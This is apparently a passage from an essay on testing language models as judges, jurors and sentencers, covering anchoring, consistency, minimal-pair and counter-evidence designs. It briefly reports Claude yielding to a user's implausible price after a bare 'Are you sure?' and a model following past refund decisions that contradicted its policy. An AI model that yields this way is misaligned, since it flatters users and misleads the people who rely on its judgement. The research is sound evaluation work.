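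GPT-4o looks most rigid in its responses to Posner and Saran's attempts to change its decisions. In some prompts they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in others they explicitly told it to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a summary that Claude wrote and they lightly edited, reports that GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The prediction task is stronger evidence of rigidity, because the defendant's character is clearly relevant to how 31 real judges would rule. GPT-4o should have used it in the forecast, whatever the correct theory of law.

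### GPT-5 and the car accident

Posner and Saran's second paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), compares GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on the question of which state's law governs a claim for damages after a car accident. The judges' decisions come from an experiment in Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024). The experiment varied the state where the court sits (Wyoming or South Dakota), the state where the accident happened (Kansas or Nebraska), and which side attracted sympathy.

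Wyoming follows an old rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota applies a more flexible standard and looks for the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which usually points to the state where both parties live. If the accident happens in one state and both parties live in the other, the expected answers are:

| Court | Accident in Kansas, parties from Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, parties from Kansas |
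|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| South Dakota | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

A model that always chose Kansas would be right in two of the four cells. So would one that always chose the place of the accident, or always chose the parties' home state. To get all four right, it has to combine the court's location with the accident's. GPT-5 made no errors in any condition, and neither did Gemini 3 Pro, so no single stock answer or one-fact template explains their results. (The judges' experiment was public before GPT-5's release, so some recall is possible.)

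The human judges did much worse, and some of their errors resembled following a template. In their summary for a conflict-of-laws blog, Spamann and Klerman report that judges who should have applied the modern standard tended to decide by the place of the accident. These judges may have fallen back on the rule they knew best.

In an early version of their paper, Klerman and Spamann report that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to cap the damages. These judges don't seem to have been correcting harsh results case by case, for example by ignoring a cap they thought unfair to a badly injured person. If they had been, their departures from the law should have depended more on how sympathetic each side was, but the researchers found no sign of this, only a general lean towards plaintiffs.

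Posner and Saran count every departure from the law as an error, and concede that this may be unfair under South Dakota's standard, which leaves judges some discretion. This scoring may also overstate GPT-5's performance. A model that applies a flexible standard as if it were a fixed rule will score perfectly as long as the researchers' answer key also treats the standard as fixed. Posner and Saran leave open whether error-free formalism makes models better or worse judges than people. On a technical question with an agreed answer, it seems to make them better. The experiment doesn't include a "broken leg", an unusual fact that justifies departing from the usual rule, so it can't show how GPT-5 would handle one.

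### Sentences close to the average judge

Two studies from the University of Haifa compare the criminal sentences that models and human judges give. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), GPT, Gemini and Claude sentenced the defendants in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, that 123 retired judges had also decided. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. Each model's sentences were also closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The paper presents this as a sign that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than people.

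A fixed answer could get the same result. Suppose the judges' sentences average 6 years in one case and 4 in the other, with a standard deviation of 2 years in both. If the sentences follow a bell curve, a judge's sentence differs from the case's average by about 1.6 years on average. A program that prints "5 years" for both cases would be only 1 year from each average, and its answer would never vary. A program that gives a typical sentence for each offence would come closer still, while reading only the charge. Two cases are too few to distinguish these programs from a model that weighs the facts.

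The judges' average is a reasonable benchmark in that averaging 123 sentences removes most of the noise, leaving a standard error of less than 0.2 years in this example. But it doesn't remove a bias that the judges share. A model can therefore beat the judges on this measure and still be further from the right sentence, contrary to the study's argument that it would be closer to any plausible correct sentence. Suppose the judges average 6 years, with a standard deviation of 2, and the right sentence is 8. A model that gives 4.5 is 1.5 years from the average but 3.5 years from the right sentence, while the judges' typical error is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 years.

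The other study, *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), used real criminal cases and found that the models' sentences correlated strongly with those the courts had imposed. This is better evidence that models respond to the facts, because giving every case the same sentence couldn't produce a correlation. The models' sentences were also about as severe as the courts' overall, which a correlation alone wouldn't guarantee.

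If differences between types of offence account for 64% of the variance in real sentences, a model that gives every burglar one fixed sentence and every robber another can reach a correlation of √0.64 = 0.8 with those sentences. It would treat a reluctant lookout and the leader of the gang alike. The correlation among cases with the same charge would be more informative, because the model couldn't raise it just by knowing the charge.

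The pilot study also found that different models agreed with one another, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the models' errors are correlated. Courts' actual sentences are also an imperfect standard. If prosecutors' demands influence those sentences, a model that matches them closely may have learned that influence too.

### Consistent jurors with a shared bias

A model can also be consistent and still plainly fail to ignore an irrelevant detail. In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet act as jurors in a sexual assault case that human mock jurors had judged earlier. They varied the defendant's race and social status, whether he faced one allegation or five, and whether the report came 5, 20 or 35 years after the event. Each model answered each of the 24 versions 32 times, for 2,304 responses in all.

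The models were more consistent than people but, like the human jurors, rated White defendants as more likely to be guilty than Black defendants. Race is irrelevant to guilt under every theory of law discussed here, so the ratings should not have varied with it, and equity cannot justify the difference.

The other effects are harder to classify. Both people and models gave higher guilt ratings when there were five allegations than when there was one. Allegations from five independent accusers do bear on guilt, but most legal systems restrict evidence of a defendant's other offences because juries tend to give it too much weight. Models also gave higher ratings when the delay was shorter, while the delay hardly affected people's ratings. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the models treating memories of recent events as stronger, which is relevant if it holds for traumatic memories.

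The models' average estimate of the probability of guilt was 64%, compared with 59% for people, but they gave guilty verdicts only 21% of the time, compared with 49%. Their threshold for conviction was apparently higher. This is arguably the better way to apply the standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, because a 64% probability of guilt should lead to an acquittal under that standard.

The equation in *Noise* implies that a consistent juror with a racial bias makes a smaller total error than an inconsistent one with the same bias. But the average gap in how the two jurors treat White and Black defendants is the same, and running a consistent model a thousand more times would only measure that gap more precisely.

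## Tests that would tell reasoning, confidence and templates apart

*Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* tested five language models on a pricing question, 20 times under each of two anchor conditions. The anchors affected GPT-4o's and GPT-4.5's prices. The other three models each gave the same answer in all 40 runs. That result is consistent with reasoning that doesn't depend on the anchor, high certainty, a template or a constant answer.

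Six other experiments could tell these explanations apart. The table lists what each explanation predicts for the shoplifter case in each experiment. "High certainty" means that the dice roll shifts the probabilities of the model's possible answers, but not enough to change which is most likely. A template's triggers are the surface features of a prompt that cause the model to use it. A model with a constant answer gives six months whatever the prompt contains.

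| Test | Anchor-independent reasoning | High certainty | Template | Constant answer | Pairs it can't separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the dice with relevant facts | Facts move the sentence, dice never do | Dice move it in unclear cases | Only triggers move it | Nothing moves it | Reasoning and certainty, if every case is clear; reasoning and template, if every fact varied is a trigger |
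| Minimal pair with one relevant fact changed | Fitting change | Change if the fact outweighs the head start | Change only if the fact is a trigger | No change | Reasoning and certainty; template and constant, if the fact is no trigger |
| New case matched to a famous one | Equally good answers | Dice matter more if the model is less sure | Familiar answer while the triggers remain | Same answer | Any pair, if both cases deserve the same answer and the model stays sure |
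| Dice total of 9, then a guideline of 9 months | Follows only the guideline | Keeps its answer both times, or moves both times | Keeps its answer unless "guideline" is a trigger | Keeps its answer both times | Any two of certainty, template and constant |
| Full answer probabilities | Dice leave them unchanged | Dice shift them | Little or no shift | No shift | Any two of reasoning, template and constant |
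| Counter-evidence | Gives way to good evidence only | Gives way if the push is strong enough | Gives way only to triggers | Never gives way | Reasoning and certainty; template and constant |

### A crossed experiment from prompts to verdict

In an example of the crossed test, with invented numbers throughout, the experimenter writes four versions of the shoplifter's file. In the first, the shoplifter has no record. In the second, this is her twelfth theft. In the third, it is her twelfth theft and she threatens a cashier with a knife. In the fourth, which is deliberately unclear, it is her fourth theft and a friend says a man forced her to steal.

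Before any model sees the files, a panel of judges sentences the defendant in each one. The judges agree closely on 2, 6 and 12 months for the clear cases, but their sentences for the unclear one range from 2 to 6 months.

Each file comes in three versions: without dice, with a dice total of 3, and with a dice total of 9. This makes 12 prompts. The experimenter writes each prompt in ten wordings and runs each wording four times at temperature 1, for a total of 480 answers per model.

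Suppose Model D and Model E both gave six months in every run of an ordinary dice study, which used only the twelve-theft file. In the crossed experiment their average sentences, in months, are:

| Case | Panel | D, no dice | D, dice 3 | D, dice 9 | E, no dice | E, dice 3 | E, dice 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Twelfth theft | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
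| Twelfth theft, knife | 12 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Unclear | 2–6 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Both models give a first offender a lighter sentence, so neither has a constant answer.

Next, the experimenter compares the size of the changes. Between the lightest and the heaviest clear case, the panel's sentence rises by 10 months, D's by 9.4 and E's by 4.1. E matches the panel's 4-month increase from no record to twelve thefts, but adds only 0.1 months for the knife, where the panel adds 6. Its total rise is 41% of the panel's, but this doesn't mean it responds less strongly to every fact. E seems to give one sentence to people with a clean record and another to everyone else. Its six-month sentence in the unclear case also fits that pattern.

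The dice have no effect on either model in the clear cases, but they move D's sentence in the unclear case from 2.9 to 4.4 months, an effect of 1.5/6, or 25%. To check that this isn't chance, the experimenter should treat the ten wordings, not the 40 answers, as the sample, because answers to the same wording resemble one another. If the effect varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.9 months, its standard error is 0.9/√10, or about 0.28 months, and the 1.5-month effect is more than five times that.

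The conclusion is that D weighs the facts and is unaffected by the dice only where it is confident, while E probably uses a template. Both got a perfect score in the ordinary dice study. D would have shown reasoning independent of the anchor if its answers in the unclear case had averaged 3.6 months under all three dice conditions, with individual answers still spread over several months.

The scale also has to leave room for ratings to rise or fall. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, had five models rate the moral character of a woman in three versions of a story: nothing happens to her at a party, a man assaults her, or he assaults her after she withdraws her consent. ChatGPT 5 Instant averaged 9.0 in all three. Since the scale ended at 9, the model could not have rated her higher after the assault.

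### Single changes and changes by chance

Model D might still be using a template, though a larger one than E's, in which the word "knife" triggers a year in prison. A minimal pair can test this. In the new version, the woman threatens nobody, but the things she steals include a kitchen knife in its packaging. If D still gives her 11.5 months, it was reacting to the word, since there is no longer a threat to justify the heavier sentence.

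In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) made minimal pairs from 1,100 Chinese court judgments by changing one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial online. They gave the pairs to 16 models. They measured inconsistency as the share of judgments in which a model's output changed when the detail did, averaged over 65 kinds of detail.

A model that samples its answers will change some of them anyway. Suppose it gives six months in 90% of runs and five months in the rest. Two runs of the very same prompt then agree only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so a measure of this kind would report 18% inconsistency for a detail that had no effect at all. (Hu and colleagues also test whether the sentences shift in one direction, which chance changes wouldn't do systematically.)

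Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, remove the chance part by sending every original prompt twice. They tested eight decision models, including Jev, and seven language models on choosing the better of two answers to a question. The consistency rate *CR* is the share of prompts that get the same verdict both times. The robustness rate *RR* is the share of verdicts that stay the same after an irrelevant change, such as a fake citation in the worse answer. The bias is the share of verdicts that the change alters beyond those that repetition alters:

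*E* = (1 − *RR*) − (1 − *CR*) = *CR* − *RR*

For the model above, repetition gives *CR* = 0.82. If the dice have no effect, *RR* is also 0.82 and *E* is 0. If *RR* falls to 0.70, then *E* = 0.12, so the dice changed 12% of the answers beyond chance. The formula can slightly understate the bias, because a chance change sometimes cancels a change that the dice caused. Lukassen and colleagues report a bias only when the whole 95% interval for *E* lies above 0.05.

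In one of their twelve tests, a changed verdict is the right reaction. Both answers reach the correct result, but the researchers break the reasoning in the better one, so the other becomes the better answer. A judge that keeps its verdict has now failed, and *RR* counts failures. Even a judge that always notices the broken reasoning would sometimes return to its old verdict by chance, in about 1 − *CR* of cases. Subtracting these gives

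*E* = *RR* − (1 − *CR*) = *RR* + *CR* − 1

Three imaginary judges show how the two formulas work together:

| Judge | *CR* | *RR*, irrelevant change | *E* | *RR*, broken reasoning | *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict only for good reason | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never changes its verdict | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

A judge that never changes its verdict looks perfect when the reasoning is intact, but not when it is broken. A judge that decides by coin toss looks perfect in both tests, so *E* is of little use without the consistency rate and the accuracy, which Lukassen and colleagues also measure.

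Each of the eight decision models showed a bias in three to eight of the twelve tests. Emotional tone affected them most. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The language models from 2026 did better.

### New cases matched to famous ones

Haas and colleagues propose testing models on questions the models have not seen. This works best when each new question is paired with a closely matched, well-known one, because otherwise a poor result might only mean that the new question was harder.

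Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, built such twins for five classic psychology experiments, pairing the textbook version of each with one that has the same structure but invented content. Bose ran every version both with and without telling the model which experiment it was in.

In the original conformity experiment, people often gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after several others had given it. gpt-oss-120b never followed the group when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model followed the group 83% of the time with lines and 39% with invented strings of symbols. An experimenter who had run only the named textbook version would have reported strong social pressure, although much of the effect depended on the name and the familiar material.

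In the anchoring test, by contrast, naming the experiment made little difference, but the content made a large one. Anchors had no effect when gpt-oss-120b was asked about facts it could know, but its estimates of invented quantities followed the anchors almost completely. The model therefore seems to have resisted anchors because it knew the answers, rather than through a general ability to ignore irrelevant numbers.

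Bose points out that following the anchor may have been rational, because nobody can know the price of an invented commodity and the anchor was the only information the model had. The new questions were unfamiliar, but they also gave the model less information.

A new twin for the shoplifter therefore needs as many usable facts as the original. It might describe a man caught for the twelfth time stealing diesel from a farm, with a file of the same length and a panel that agrees on six months. If his sentence changes with the dice but the shoplifter's does not, the model's answer in the famous case probably held steady because the case was familiar. If both get six months whatever the dice show, the model may still be giving that answer regardless of the facts, so some twins should also have a version that deserves a different sentence.

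### Making the same number relevant

A relevance-reversal test puts the same number into two versions of a case file, one where it should affect the answer and one where it should not. In the shoplifter's file, the number 9 could be a binding guideline of 9 months for a twelfth theft or a dice total. A model that reasons from the case should give about nine months with the guideline and six with the dice total.

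The number in the dice prompt may have had no effect because the model ignored it as irrelevant, or because no number in that place could have changed the answer. The dice prompt alone can't show which, but the guideline prompt tests the second possibility. A model that always gives the same answer will stay at six months, as will one using a template triggered by "shoplifting". A very confident model may also stay there, because the guideline has to outweigh the same initial preference for six months as the dice did.

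Jhang comes close to this design with the factual questions described earlier, where the same number came from a random-number generator or from a reliable source. His measure of selectivity is the difference between the two anchoring indices:

*S* = *AI*(reliable source) − *AI*(random number)

This invented example uses months instead of his logarithms. Guidelines of 3 and 9 months lead to sentences of 3.6 and 8.4 months, a pull of 4.8/6 = 0.80. Dice totals of 3 and 9 lead to sentences of 5.9 and 6.1 months, a pull of 0.03. Selectivity, the difference between the two pulls, is then 0.77. A model that ignores every number and one that copies every number would both score 0 (0 − 0 and 1 − 1), so an experimenter has to report both pulls as well as the difference.

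A model that knows the true answer, and so ignores Jhang's inaccurate "reliable source", also gets a low selectivity score even though its answer is correct. A sentencing test avoids this problem because a binding guideline changes the correct answer.

According to Jhang, AnchorBench, which Borjigin, Hermann and colleagues presented at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2026, also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones. It does so across several ways of inserting the anchor into the prompt, which makes it broader than a test with one slot-machine sentence. But a plausible anchor can still be irrelevant. Nine months is a plausible sentence for the shoplifter even when the number comes from dice, and a model that discounted only implausible numbers would ignore a dice total of 900 and follow a total of 9.

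The reversal also has a weakness, because the guideline prompt contains legal words that the dice prompt lacks, and a model using a template might copy any number that follows "guideline". This is plausible, given that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed past refund decisions that contradicted the policy in its prompt. Prompts with guidelines that don't apply, such as one of 9 months for burglary or one that parliament repealed last year, would test for this. Only a model that checks whether the guideline fits will follow the right one and ignore the others.

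Real cases could also supply reversals. Hu and colleagues left certain crimes out of their comparisons because the detail they were changing could matter in law, as a defendant's occupation may in a bribery case. That was the right choice for a study of unfairness, but a good judge might respond to occupation in the cases they left out. Testing those cases separately would show whether a model ignores occupation in theft and uses it in bribery, or does the same thing in both.

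### Reading the full probabilities

If the dice push on an answer without changing it, the push should show in the probabilities. Besides the changes in log-odds reported earlier, Owusu and colleagues measured how far the anchors moved the average answer, as a share of the range of the options. For high anchors in the two Llama models, the results were:

| Model | Change in log-odds | Change in average answer |
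|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −0.31 | +4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | −1.41 | +2.3% |

The push was about four and a half times as strong in the instruction-tuned model, yet that model's average answer moved roughly half as far. High certainty would produce this pattern, as the earlier head-start example showed. The pattern doesn't prove high certainty, because the log-odds compare only two of the nine options and the average depends on all of them. But researchers who recorded only average answers would have ranked the instruction-tuned model as more resistant.

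Lukassen and colleagues read the probabilities of their decision models in a similar way. For each prompt they take the probability *p* of one of the answers, its probability *p̂* after the change, and its probability *p′* when they simply send the original again. They then compare

Δ*p* = average of (*p̂* − *p*)

with the noise floor

*σ*₀ = average of |*p′* − *p*|

which is how far the probability moves when nothing has changed. A shift well above the noise floor is hard to put down to chance. One near zero is harder to interpret, because Δ*p* keeps the signs, so pushes in opposite directions cancel.

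Lukassen and colleagues found that most of their tests mainly changed verdicts the decision model had been unsure of. Similarly, Owusu and Feldman found that models resisted anchors when they were confident, whether or not they were right. We would expect this pattern if uniform answers came from high certainty, which is a reason to include unclear cases in any test. Lukassen and colleagues also found that good calibration did not protect models against bias. A model can be right in 80% of the cases where it states 80% confidence and still change its verdict for a bad reason.

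Experimenters can't see the probabilities of many commercial models, so they have to estimate them from repeated runs. In the earlier example of a favourite that starts with a probability of 0.99, the dice raised the chance of nine months from about 1% to about 3%. Detecting that difference with 80% power at the 5% level takes more than 750 runs for each dice total.

If a model reasons in writing before it answers, then once it has written that six months seems right, it will give "six" nearly all the probability, whatever it was likely to answer at the start. The test should therefore measure the share of complete runs that end in six months.

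### Adding evidence against the answer

A judge who sentenced someone to six months for shoplifting based on the facts should reconsider if the shop's camera shows someone else taking the goods, but a model that gives the same answer whatever the facts will not change it.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, tried something similar with medical exam questions. Their system takes eight answers from a model, and they examined the questions on which all eight agreed at once. On the MedQA benchmark, 100 of 746 such answers (13.4%) were wrong, and counting votes couldn't show which, because the count was the same for every question.

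The researchers therefore had the model write search queries for evidence against its own answer. The system retrieved documents for those queries, and the model answered eight more times with the documents in its prompt and an instruction to play devil's advocate. The instruction allowed the model to revise its answer but didn't require a change. Across tests on three models of about 8 billion parameters, the counter-evidence flipped 14.0–26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers and 3.3–5.5% of the correct ones.

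The gap is much more informative when an answer flips than when it survives, and surviving a challenge of this kind adds very little support for an answer. At the most favourable rates, about 27 of the 100 wrong answers in the MedQA set of 746 would flip, as would about 21 of the 646 correct ones. More than half of the flipped answers would therefore be wrong. But about 73 of the roughly 698 surviving answers would also be wrong, an error rate of 10.5%, which is only slightly better than the 13.4% before the test.

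Wang and colleagues expect a model to keep an answer that rests on knowledge when challenged, because it can explain why the objection fails. High certainty would produce the same gap between right and wrong answers if the models were less sure of their wrong ones. Unanimous answers don't rule that out, because a model that gives its most likely answer a probability of 90% will still produce it eight times in a row 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Comparing right and wrong answers that started with the same probability would help separate the two explanations.

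A model may also change its answer just because someone questioned it. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" once often made Claude replace its recommended price with the one the user had suggested, even when the user's price was implausible. ChatGPT revised its recommendations more cautiously. If a test always presented evidence along with the challenge, Claude's changes would look like openness to evidence.

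The shoplifter's case needs at least three follow-ups. One reports the camera footage, another only asks whether the model is sure, and a third adds an irrelevant objection of the same length, such as a complaint about the shop's opening hours. A model with good judgement would change the sentence after the footage and keep it after the other two. A model that changes the sentence all three times is yielding to pressure, and its steady answers in the dice study would be weak evidence of how it treats facts.

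### Old cases in disguise, stated reasons and disputed facts

A newly written case is rarely entirely new. Liu changed the names, settings and numbers in published vignettes so that models could not recite the published answers. This makes verbatim recall unlikely, but the features that trigger a template remain. Bose concedes that even when content is invented, nobody can verify that it is absent from the training data. An experimenter could treat novelty as a matter of degree and write versions at increasing distances from the original: the same shoplifter with a new name, then a diesel thief, then someone who breaks an unfamiliar rule in an invented country. Answers that get steadily worse with distance would suggest reliance on the original, provided that the panel finds the distant cases no harder.

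Reading a model's stated reasons can't replace these tests, because those reasons may not be the ones that determined its answer. In Bose's conformity experiment, gpt-oss-120b sometimes stated the correct length of the line and then wrote that it was following the group. Bose takes this as evidence that the model hadn't misread the lines, but not as showing how the model reached its answer.

Wang and colleagues use reasons more cautiously, checking whether the eight explanations behind a unanimous answer support one another. They expect knowledge to produce one shared explanation and a misconception to produce several. This check could catch a model that generates a new justification each time, but it would miss a template that includes its own explanation, because all eight copies would agree.

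A better use of stated reasons is to choose the next minimal pair. If the model writes that it gave six months because the woman showed no remorse, the experimenter adds a sincere apology and runs the case again. If the sentence stays at six months, lack of remorse was probably not what produced it, unless another reason was enough by itself. (MORPH-1K, which collected lists of relevant features without verdicts, couldn't make this check.)

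Every test except reading the probabilities also needs somebody to say which facts ought to matter, and experts may disagree. Liu asked models to sentence a doctor and a receptionist who had each stolen from patients, and counted a longer sentence for the doctor as a bias in favour of ordinary people over prestigious ones. DeepSeek V3.1 gave the doctor 3.14 years and the receptionist 2.08. But a court might well consider the doctor's theft a worse betrayal because patients place more trust in a doctor. On that view, DeepSeek's sentences reflected a relevant difference that the models treating both defendants alike failed to take into account.

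An experimenter can reduce this problem by asking the panel which details are relevant, as well as what sentence to give, and by reporting disputed details separately. The undisputed pairs are enough to identify a judge who gives every defendant six months.

Small design choices can matter as much as large ones. To show this, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes 2,430 versions of a single anchoring test, combining nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for extreme answers. A researcher who could choose among these versions after seeing the results could probably find support for either side of the argument about uniform answers. The experimenter in the shoplifter's case should therefore publish the files, the panel's sentences and the size of effect that would count before running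 the first prompt.
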